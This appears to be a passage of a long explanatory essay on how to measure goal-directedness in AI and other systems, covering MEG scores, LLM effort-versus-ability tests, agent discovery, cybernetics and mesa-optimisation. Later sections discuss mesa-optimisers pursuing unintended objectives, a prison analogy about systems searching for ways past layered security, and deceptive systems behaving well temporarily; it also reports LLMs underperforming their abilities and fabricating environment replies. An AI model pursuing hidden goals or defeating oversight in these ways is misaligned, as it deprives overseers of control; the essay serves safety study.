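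When the objective is unknown, the observer can represent it with a neural network and adjust the network and β together. This search may stop at a local maximum, so the result is a lower bound on the score.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its action would take it. The goal square is worth 10 points, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

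In one experiment they took policies that usually make the best move but, with probability ε, make a random one.

| Share of random moves (ε) | Score for the known objective | Score for the best objective found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should, but the scores in the first column are surprisingly low. An optimal policy for the one-square goal scored 37.8 nats in the other experiment, so making a tenth of the moves at random seems to remove nearly all of the evidence that the agent is pursuing its actual objective. This is probably because MEG's model agents avoid serious mistakes more than minor ones, whereas random moves beside a cliff include some very serious ones. Fitting those mistakes requires a β so low that the model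 also predicts the good moves badly. If so, a system can score low because its mistakes don't fit the model, rather than because it barely has a goal.

The other experiment made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three or four squares along the edge of the grid. Each policy was optimal for its own goal.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the known objective | Score for the best objective found |
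|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the known objective roughly halves between the smallest goal and the largest, though it rises slightly at the last step. MacDermott and colleagues' explanation is that more policies satisfy a larger goal, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation.

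The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal. An objective that rewards only the nearest goal squares therefore predicts its path better than the objective that produced it. This is a good reason not to treat the highest-scoring objective as the system's real one. In this grid, an agent that would accept any of four squares behaves like one that would accept only some of them. In the top row, a network flexible enough to represent the true reward should have scored at least 37.8, but the search reached only 34.3 on average.

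Xu and Rivera look for narrow goals more directly. In Taxi, a standard simulated driving task, they trained 50 policies on random rewards spread over the states and 50 on rewards confined to very few states. They then trained a classifier to tell which kind of reward had produced a policy, and it did so fairly reliably. The classifier gives a graded measure without having to identify the objective itself, but it measures how concentrated the reward was, which is only one part of what people mean by having a goal.

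### Limits of the score

The choice of variables affects a maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) score the most. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little, because the text is its action. If the observer leaves out a variable that the system's goal depends on, the score may be misleadingly low. The score can also depend on whether the observer records an outcome in fine detail or only as yes or no. They conclude that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, and that a system may have goals even when those variables provide no evidence of them.

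The calculation also requires access to the environment. The observer can use recordings in place of the system's policy, but still has to find out what other policies would have achieved, which recordings alone don't show. Finding this out is easy in a gridworld but hard in a company's computer network. The calculation may be intractable in large environments, and experiments so far have been small.

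Finally, the score describes behaviour only in the circumstances where the observer measured it. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend all their time in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. An objective may also predict behaviour well only because it coincides with another objective in those circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment could distinguish the two objectives, but leave this to future work.

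### Skill and effort

A low score can also come from incompetence. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like MEG don't separate how hard a system tries from how able it is. Tom Everitt is an author of both papers. The later one defines goal-directedness as a fraction:

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with the system's abilities − random performance)

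Suppose one mouse always follows its nose, which points the right way 80% of the time. Another has a perfect nose but ignores it 20% of the time. Both get the cheese 80% of the time, for an expected utility of 0.6. The first mouse does as well as it can with its nose, so its fraction is 0.6/0.6 = 1. The second could have achieved a utility of 1, so its fraction is 0.6/1 = 0.6. Systems that do worse than random get a negative value, which removes the puzzle about minimisers.

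MEG gives both mice 0.19 if the observer records only where the cheese is. If the observer also records what each mouse smells and treats that as the information the mouse has, the first mouse becomes perfectly predictable and scores 0.69. MEG can therefore allow for a limitation if the observer knows how to write it into the model. The objection is much stronger for language models, because nobody can write down their limitations this way.

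Everitt and colleagues instead estimate a model's abilities from its performance on parts of the task. In one test, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded how far off it was. They then simulated the towers the model would build if it always measured that carefully, and compared these with the towers it actually built. Most of the eight models they tested in March and April 2025 performed worse than their abilities allowed, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only moderately.

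The method splits a task into parts, so it may miss an ability needed to combine them. A model that takes fewer measurements during a larger task may be putting in less effort or be worse at keeping track of several steps. Calculating the fraction also requires an objective set by the experimenter, so the method can't reveal an unknown one.

### Can the score be objective?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their case consists of variations on the mouse example.

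In the first variation there is no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese optimally. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. This is a fair objection to the informal definition, under which a system is goal-directed if the hypothesis that it is optimising predicts its behaviour well. It doesn't apply to the formula, which gives every mouse in that grid a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But a score of zero means that the objective predicts behaviour no better than chance, so none of these behaviours is goal-directed at all.

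An agent's false beliefs are a bigger problem for MEG, which can't account for them unless the observer finds variables to represent them. Suppose instead that the mouse smells cheese that somebody removed a minute ago, and runs straight to the empty spot. Most people would say it is looking for cheese, yet it scores zero for getting cheese because it can't get any. The observer could restore the score by measuring goal-directedness towards the source of the smell, but would have to think of doing so.

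Rajcic and Søgaard more or less accept that replacing the mouse with a stone adds little. A stone can't move, so it has no influence and scores zero. They think their next example is less clear. In it, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes. They say that whether the theorem about influence covers this case depends on how we formalise it, since the mouse's choices could lead to different states with the same utility. They are right about the theorem, which concerns cases where no causal path leads from the decision to the utility. But we don't need the theorem to work out the score here. If every policy has the same expected utility, the random policy is the only one we can use to predict the mouse's behaviour, and the score is zero however we draw the causal diagram. The score could rise above zero only if we also gave the mouse a preference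 about how or when it falls in, which would be a different objective.

Their point about granularity is stronger. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player might want to win, or to win within a certain time. MEG requires a definite utility function, so the observer has to choose one description before calculating anything. Comparing scores can sometimes help to choose between descriptions. If there is cheddar at one end of the grid and brie at the other, and the mouse always goes to the cheddar, it scores 0.69 for wanting cheddar and 0 for wanting any cheese, because it would get cheese either way. If the grid contains only cheddar, both descriptions score the same, and no calculation on that behaviour can separate them. The example doesn't show that the formula is wrong, but like the four-square CliffWorld agent, it counts against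 any claim that a high score identifies *the* goal.

The last variation has two mice, each of which smells the cheese and watches the other. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that each mouse's decision then depends on the other's, which puts a loop in the causal diagram, and MEG requires a diagram without loops. Predicting the mice becomes a problem in game theory, with each reasoning about the other's reasoning, and the computation required grows exponentially. An observer can often avoid the loop itself. If the mice move at the same moment, neither can react to the other's current move, and if one reacts to an earlier move, the diagram can show the moves in order. The observer can also treat one mouse as part of the other's environment.

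However, that solution can lower a mouse's score even when its behaviour stays the same. Suppose the second mouse is faster and always gets the cheese. The first mouse runs towards the cheese exactly as before, but can no longer affect who eats it, so its score for getting the cheese drops from 0.69 to 0. As with the missing cheese, the score depends on what the mouse can achieve, not on what it is trying to do. Among people, companies and AI systems that adapt to one another, this problem could matter much more than the cases of stones and black holes.

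Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures show only how well an observer's model fits a system. They would still accept them as tools if researchers stated the assumptions openly. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour arises by watching many agents interact in simulations, without specifying goals beforehand.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that to decide whether something is an agent, an observer has to choose a *reference frame*: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful, and what counts as adapting. Maximum entropy is one of the principles they list for ruling out trivial goals, such as a broken thermostat's "goal" of always setting the room to 20 degrees. They call the choice of frame arbitrary,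 but they also suggest, following Dennett, that we might choose frames by how well they predict and explain.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. But a MEG score, like the number of bits that a short objective saves, is fixed once the observer has chosen a frame. A more serious worry is that two observers with different frames may be unable to compare their results. Physicists who measure speeds from different trains have a rule for converting one result into the other. MEG has a partial equivalent in the theorem about intermediate goals, which guarantees that one choice of variables can't score lower than another. When the theorem's condition fails, as it does when only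 the mouse's final position was recorded, one observer can correctly calculate the maximum score and another can correctly calculate zero.

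## What does changing the system's circumstances reveal?

Every morning a robot mouse starts at the bottom of a maze and drives to the cheese in the right-hand corner. It may be heading for the cheese or for that corner, or it may just be repeating a fixed list of movements. All three explanations predict the same route, so watching the mouse for another month wouldn't favour any of them. An experimenter who can alter the maze may need only a few more runs to tell them apart.

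| Change | Fixed movements | Heading for the corner | Heading for the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route but leave a detour | Hits the barrier | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |
| Move the cheese to the left-hand corner | Goes right | Goes right | Goes left |
| Reverse the steering | Goes left | Corrects itself and goes right | Corrects itself and goes right |

Suppose the mouse goes the wrong way in one run out of ten. If it goes left three times after the cheese has moved, the odds that it is seeking the cheese rather than the corner rise by a factor of 9³ = 729. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter with full control of the environment can recover almost the whole reward function of a perfectly rational agent. A MEG score, by contrast, covers only the circumstances in which it was measured. But the experimenter has to think of an explanation before testing it.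 If the mouse heads for anything yellow, moving the cheese won't reveal this, but replacing it with a yellow sponge would.

### Steering by error

During the Second World War, scientists began to define purpose by this kind of adjustment. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of feedback.

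Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship fits this definition. Although a clock is designed for a purpose, its behaviour isn't purposeful in this sense because its hands aren't moving towards any final position.

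The torpedo relies on *negative feedback*, meaning its current error controls its next movement. Suppose it points 40 degrees away from the ship and each correction removes half the error. The error falls to 20, 10 and then 5 degrees, and if the ship turns, the corrections start again from the new error. But if each correction is 2.2 times the error, an error of 10 degrees becomes 12 degrees on the other side, then 14.4, then 17.3, and the torpedo swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing further and further as they lift a glass of water, until the water spills.

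Later philosophers developed these ideas into a general theory of goals. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) summarises this theory using two properties. A system is *plastic* if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A hunting falcon has both properties, because it can start from anywhere over a field and changes course when its prey runs.

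This theory doesn't depend on the system's history. A homing missile that came together by accident would still have a goal, and a weapon might pursue people its designers never meant it to harm. Plasticity and persistence can therefore be evidence of a goal even for an observer who has no optimisation prior.

### A ball in a bowl and a cat at an empty hole

A ball in a bowl seems to have both properties too, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if someone pushes it away. If the bowl is tilted, the ball moves to the new lowest point, so even moving the target doesn't distinguish the ball from a system with a goal.

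Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that only active behaviour can be purposeful, so they can reply that the ball has no purpose. It is passive because all its energy comes from whoever lifted or pushed it. But they also classify a bird's soaring flight as passive, which would rule out purpose in a falcon that soars while looking for prey.

A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl can cope with very few obstacles. If we glue a low ridge across the side of the bowl, the ball may stop behind it, even though a centimetre's climb would let it reach the bottom. We can predict this failure by assuming that the ball rolls downhill, but not by assuming that it seeks the bottom. So the ball fails Bennett's test, which requires that attributing a goal add something to the best mechanical account.

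Another standard objection concerns systems whose goal is out of reach or doesn't exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat never catches anything that would show what it was after, and its crouching is as consistent with waiting for a bird as with waiting for a mouse. The torpedo that always overshoots raises the same problem.

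The usual reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby shows how hard it is to turn this into a definition. If the cat's owner had offered it salmon at that moment, the cat would have ignored the mouse. The cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, although it wasn't crouching there for cream. Adding "unless an obstacle gets in the way" makes the claim trivially true if an obstacle is anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse.

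Philosophers who tried to define fragility by what would happen if someone struck an object ran into similar difficulties. Many now treat fragility as a real property that explains these facts about what would happen, rather than as the facts themselves. Tugby explores treating goals the same way.

An experimenter who wants evidence rather than a definition can avoid many of these problems. They can release a mouse on several days when there is no salmon in the house, and they can let the cat watch them block the hole with a brick. If the cat then leaves, it was probably waiting for something to come out.

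### Flint's optimising systems

In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Flint proposed a definition that resembles the cybernetic one but doesn't separate a system from the things it acts on. An *optimising system* tends to reach one of a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way. A building site is an example, if we include the workers, materials and plans. If someone knocks down a wall, the workers rebuild it.

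Flint also describes a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². If it starts at 1 and uses a step size of 0.05, its next estimates are 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410. If someone overwrites the estimate with 2 mid-run, the next value is 1.2 and the sequence continues as before. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of interference. But this program doesn't reach the square root of 2 from values outside the basin. From −1 it converges to −1.414, and from 4 its estimates swing further and further from zero.

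A satellite is not an optimising system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. Filan's bottle with its lid on isn't one either. The water has to start inside the bottle, and any that escapes doesn't return, so the basin of attraction is no larger than the target set.

A tree is an optimising system, because it grows back even if someone cuts it down to the stump. But Flint argues that no part of the tree is *the* optimiser, and that asking which part does the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This view avoids some confusing questions, including Filan's about the liver, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide which component of a machine to worry about.

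Flint accepts that the ball in the bowl counts as an optimising system but considers it a weak one. If we add a robot whose goal is to keep the ball at the bottom, the combined system can recover from many more disturbances, such as a barrier across the slope. For Flint, the ball and the robot therefore differ in degree. *Defining optimization* lists such simple systems among the difficult cases for most definitions, because people usually care about optimisation when it is surprising or impressive.

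Flint's idea of *retargetability* separates the two cases more clearly. A system is retargetable if a tiny change would give it a different target without making it less robust. Changing a few bits in the robot's memory might make it push the ball to the rim of the bowl and keep it there, but no equally small change would make the ball roll to the rim by itself.

One of Flint's readers pointed out that the definition also depends on how the observer describes the system. Suppose we attach ten switches to the bowl that spring back to "off" whenever someone flips them. The system now has 1,024 times as many starting configurations but no more target configurations. It looks like a far more powerful optimiser, although the ball behaves as before.

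### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't change if the pipe gets wider. The paper argues that measures based on description length can wrongly classify such a rock as an agent, because they are based only on what a system actually does. Those measures also work poorly for very simple systems, such as the thermostat.

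Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The causal diagram has three variables:

choice → position → cheese

Each variable also has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines its value. The mechanisms here are the mouse's rule for choosing, the chance of slipping, and the chance that the cheese is on the right. The observer changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed, gives the mouse time to learn about the change, and checks whether its rule for choosing has changed.

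| Chance of slipping | Chance cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 75% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 75% | 10% | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left if either chance changes, but will keep going right if both do. A mouse that goes right out of habit won't respond to any of these changes. If the mouse responds, the observer adds two arrows to the diagram:

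chance of slipping → rule for choosing

chance that the cheese is on the right → rule for choosing

These arrows run opposite to the original ones. The mouse slips and finds the cheese after it chooses, but the way these later events work affects how it chooses.

The observer can also find out what the mouse wants for its own sake by cutting links in the diagram. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to the ice, its position was only a means to something else. The cheese is the goal, because the mouse responds to where the cheese is and the cheese has no further effects in the diagram to cut. The experimenter can check this by making the mouse's choice irrelevant to its position. A mouse that was adapting to get the cheese will then ignore changes in the cheese's location.

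Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies all the decisions and goals if the agents always choose optimally and break ties consistently, and if the observer can freely change how each variable depends on its causes. The procedure's output depends on which variables the observer includes. If the diagram leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. The procedure also treats a person and a robot as a single agent if they share an objective.

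One of their applications corrects an earlier safety analysis. Researchers had proposed a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of each user, instead of actual clicks, and concluded that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from past user data. If people reacted differently to recommended content, the data would change, then the model's predictions, and then the recommender's policy. A recommender that adapts to how it influences people can be said to influence them in a goal-directed way, not just as a side effect.

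### Does adaptation during training count?

Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the machine on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most policies produced by reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy is usually fixed once training ends.

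They think a test for goal-directed behaviour often has to include the process that created the system, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. I would keep that test separate from a test of the finished system alone, because the two answer different questions. If we include the creation process, a bottle cap will often pass too, since its designers would have chosen another shape for a bottle with a wider neck. Adaptation through redesign or retraining is good evidence of what the makers were selecting for, but it doesn't show what the finished system will do when circumstances change and nobody retrains it, as in Filan's example of a network that tracks the wrong metric.

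A system with a fixed program can still adapt while it is running. If someone reverses a robot mouse's steering, the mouse might steer right, detect that it has moved left, and steer the other way from then on. It acts differently because its actions now have different effects. However, the experimenter has to give the system a fair chance to detect the change, because a mouse that cannot tell its steering has been reversed will go the wrong way even if its goal is to reach the cheese.

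### Separating ability from pursuit of the goal

A system may also notice a change but lack the skill to deal with it. Everitt and colleagues separate ability from effort by testing the same skill first by itself and then as part of a larger task. They then calculate the fraction described earlier, in which 0 is random performance and 1 is full use of a language model's abilities.

In the two-block tower task, the model chooses from three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, or 0.9 cm for a 9 cm block. Averaging nine measurements reduces this to 0.3 cm. Everitt and colleagues calculate the expected result as follows.

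1. They take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's actual runs.
2. To each height they add a random error, drawn from those the model made when its only task was to estimate a block's height.
3. They pick the two blocks that now seem tallest and record their true combined height.
4. For the random baseline, they record the combined height of two blocks chosen at random.

They repeat this 10,000 times and average the results. For example, suppose the blocks are 9.5, 8.5 and 6 cm tall. The three possible towers are 18, 15.5 and 14.5 cm tall, so random choice gives an average of 16 cm. If the simulated towers average 17.8 cm and the model's real ones average 17.2 cm, the model's score is (17.2 − 16)/(17.8 − 16), or about 0.67.

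In three other tasks, the model had to divide all the blocks between two towers so that the shorter one was as tall as possible. For these, the simulation also used the number of arrangements the model could generate, its errors in calculating their heights, and how well it picked the best one. In two of the tasks, the model also had to build the towers. Each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

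The eight models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. On the two tasks that involved measuring, all eight appeared to fall short of their abilities, although for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash the gap was small enough that it might have been chance. All eight measured each block fewer times within the larger tasks. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, so they must have been too high.

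A capable model could still score low. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this combined task imperfectly but scored very highly on it, because they performed about as well as their abilities allowed.

Everitt and colleagues also checked whether the models were just getting worse as the conversation grew longer. The Gemini models generally did better when taken through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation than on the whole task, so length was not the full explanation. In a test close to the cybernetic idea of persistence, a tower of blocks fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models that rebuilt most were largely those that scored highly on the main tasks, though the Gemini models didn't fit this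 pattern.

The calculation assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model also makes little effort when measuring a single block, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its score too high. A model may also score low because it has a competing objective. For instance, its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring repeatedly. A low score then shows that the model pursues the stated goal weakly, but not that it lacks goals.

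No one seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. Everitt and colleagues also tried models trained to reason at length, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

Arghal and colleagues changed circumstances more directly in experiments with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance. This is good evidence that the model wasn't following a fixed preference for certain directions.

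They also added a locked door and a key, and the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes, the model collected a useless key from one of them 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of those runs, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key. The key was therefore mostly a means to an end, but it still attracted the model when it had no use. The model may have had some tendency to collect keys for their own sake, or it may have wrongly expected to need one. Telling the model in its instructions that the grid has no doors would help to separate these explanations.

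## What does looking inside the system add?

Suppose two robots take the shortest route to a charging point on a 15-by-15 grid with walls. Before each move, the first robot traces possible routes across a map, compares their lengths and takes the first step of the shortest one. The second looks up each move in a table, where an engineer has already worked out the right direction from every square. As long as the walls and the charging point stay where they are, nobody can tell the robots apart by watching them.

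Moving a wall would distinguish the two robots, because the first would plan a new route from its updated map and the second would drive into the wall. But if the second robot's table had an entry for every possible layout, the two robots would have the same policy despite running different programs.

Nobody could build a table that large. Apart from the squares under the robot and the charging point, the grid has 223 squares that may or may not contain a wall, so there are more than 10⁶⁷ (2²²³) possible layouts. If a robot of ordinary size copes with layouts that nobody prepared it for, it must be calculating something. It needn't be comparing routes, though, because following one wall is enough to get out of many mazes.

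AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well without comparing plans, which the full program does by searching. The two are most likely to differ in unusual positions, such as one where the only winning move looks terrible until twenty moves later. The full program may find that move by searching, but the network probably won't unless its training included something similar. Someone who knows how the network works can expect this weakness, even though a hundred ordinary games might never reveal it.

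### An optimiser as a program that searches

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. By this definition, the robot that compares routes is an optimiser and the robot with the table isn't, even if they always make the same moves. A bottle cap isn't one either, because its designer did all the searching. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Evan Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as one of the alternatives.

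The definition was meant for systems produced by training. Training is itself a search through a network's possible settings for one that scores well on the trainers' objective. The resulting network usually doesn't search for anything, but it might search through plans, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser*. It compares plans using its own objective, the *mesa-objective*, which nobody specified.

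Suppose developers reward a network for reaching doors in a series of mazes, and every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of these mazes. If the developers then put the network in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may head for the furniture. No record of its behaviour in training could have ruled this out. If the network compares plans by an objective stored inside it, and the developers can read that objective, they can find the problem before the network encounters a blue door.

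Hubinger and colleagues contrast the mesa-objective with the *behavioural objective*, which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's actions. Every system has a behavioural objective, since the 1-or-0 function is always available, but only some have a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimiser to keep pursuing its objective in new surroundings, because it calculates its actions from that objective. However, they concede in a footnote that their concern is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for such optimisation.

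### Does the definition leave too much out?

The online essay *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* argues that people hardly fit the definition of a mesa-optimiser, though we are supposed to be the standard example because evolution selected our brains for reproduction and we pursue other things. It suggests that someone making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so habits and rules of thumb have already excluded most of the options. Even the final choice may not involve comparing the remaining options on any explicit scale.

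The essay also describes a network trained to collect keys in a maze. The network might only follow the wall until a key comes into view and then move towards it, though an observer would probably say that it searches for routes and picks the one that yields the most keys. It selects only the action with the highest number in its last layer. If that counted as a search through possible outputs, AlphaGo's policy network might count as an optimiser too, so the classification depends a lot on how strictly one reads "search" and "explicit". Whether or not the key-collecting network counts as an optimiser, it could competently gather keys after they have stopped being useful, which is the kind of trouble that Hubinger and colleagues worry about.

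Guided missiles raise the same difficulty. *Selection vs Control* points out that a missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by fixed formulae. Such a missile would have no goal in the sense used to define mesa-optimisers, although Rosenblueth and colleagues count it as a clear example of purposeful behaviour.

Some commenters on the essay about mesa-optimisers thought it went too far in the other direction. People do sometimes search explicitly, for instance when working out how to get out of debt. One commenter imagined a prison with five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol would walk out if she found every door open, but she spends her days reading, so the five layers hold her with 99.999% certainty. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Bob lives much like Carol but spends an hour a day planning his escape. Alice and Bob will each find a way to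 make all five layers fail at once, though Bob will take longer. For security, it matters whether any substantial part of a system's behaviour comes from a search for the wrong thing, even if most of it doesn't.

This is a good reason not to dismiss explicit search just because it is rare. But it doesn't justify using search to define having a goal, since the missile is dangerous without it. Another commenter preferred to worry about any system that is well described as pursuing a goal its trainers didn't choose, however it works inside. That seems a better way to decide which systems to fear. Search is still worth looking for, because a system that can search may find plans nobody has seen it carry out.

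### The case for judging by behaviour

If two systems would act alike in every possible situation, they would do the same good and the same harm, so it is hard to see why anyone worried about the harm should call only one of them goal-directed. Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, once argued for defining goal-directedness by behaviour alone. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he keeps the main idea that people who talk about goal-directedness care about a certain range of behaviours. He argues that even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that lead to those behaviours. But he accepts that studying a system's internals is probably the only practical way to find out what it will do in all the situations nobody has tried.

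A commenter asked about deception, since a goal-directed system could temporarily behave in any way it was physically capable of. Shimi replied that it would have to act in a goal-directed way eventually, or it would never achieve its goal. This defends the definition, but it does little to help a developer if the first such action is the harmful one. Shimi wasn't sure that anyone could detect deception from a system's structure.

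Both sides would look inside a system to predict how it will behave, but they disagree about whether "goal-directed" describes its structure or its behaviour. A more useful question is how much behaviour reveals about structure. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* offers an analogy with finite automata, simple machines that read one symbol at a time. A deterministic automaton follows a single branch, while a nondeterministic one can follow several at once. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that gives the same answers, so the answers alone can't show which kind a machine is. But the deterministic version is usually far larger, and replacing 20 states may take up to 2²⁰, or about a million. If a small machine gives answers that would require a much larger deterministic one, an observer has good reason to guess that it is nondeterministic.

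The essay conjectures that goals work similarly, so that a system that successfully pursues a complicated goal in varied enough surroundings will probably contain a representation of the goal and a separate process that optimises for it. The essay leaves open how much optimisation a collection of rules of thumb can store. AlphaGo's policy network suggests that they may store a great deal, at least for a game with fixed rules and enormous amounts of practice.

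### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

Even with full access to a machine's workings, an observer has to decide what its internal states mean. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) sets out when those states can consistently be treated as beliefs. It uses an *interpretation map*, which assigns each internal state a set of probabilities for some hidden fact about the world. The map is consistent if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the probabilities assigned to the new state are those that Bayes' rule gives after that input.

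One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails. We can interpret it as working out which of two coins somebody is tossing. Suppose one coin lands heads three times in four, the other lands tails three times in four, and the two are equally likely at first. Each head triples the odds that it is the heads-heavy coin, and each tail divides them by three. A count of 2 means odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9, and the counter passes the test at every step.

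But it also passes if the coins favour one side only two times in three. Each extra head then doubles the odds, and a count of 2 means a probability of 0.8. Nothing in the counter's workings favours one interpretation over the other. Virgo and colleagues say that, in general, we can't choose between such interpretations from the internal dynamics alone, though they suggest that a wider context might help. For example, if an engineer built the counter to sort a particular batch of coins, we would have a reason to choose the interpretation that fits that batch.

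If a machine has finitely many states, an informative interpretation is possible only when some changes of state never happen. A machine that might move from any state to any other after any input can therefore be interpreted as having only trivial beliefs. But an interpretation can be consistent and still false, because the test ignores what is producing the inputs. For example, the counter might be responding to a faulty switch when there is no coin. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) likewise allows that a system might "believe" it is connected to a different environment from the real one.

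*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* adds goals by requiring the system to act optimally given the beliefs that the map assigns to it. An agent is then a system together with such an interpretation, so the same machine can be two different agents.

Suppose the counter controls a device that, after each toss, can either guess which coin is in use or pass. The device guesses only when one side leads by at least two.

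| Interpretation | Probability at a lead of 1 | Probability at a lead of 2 | Payoffs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins favour one side 3 times in 4 | 0.75 | 0.9 | gain 1 if right, lose 5 if wrong |
| Coins favour one side 2 times in 3 | 0.67 | 0.8 | gain 1 if right, lose 3 if wrong |

Guessing is worthwhile only above a probability of 0.83 if a mistake carries a loss of 5, and above 0.75 if the loss is 3. So the device may have strong beliefs and assign a large loss to mistakes, or have weaker beliefs and assign a smaller loss. An engineer could inspect every wire and still not know which combination it has.

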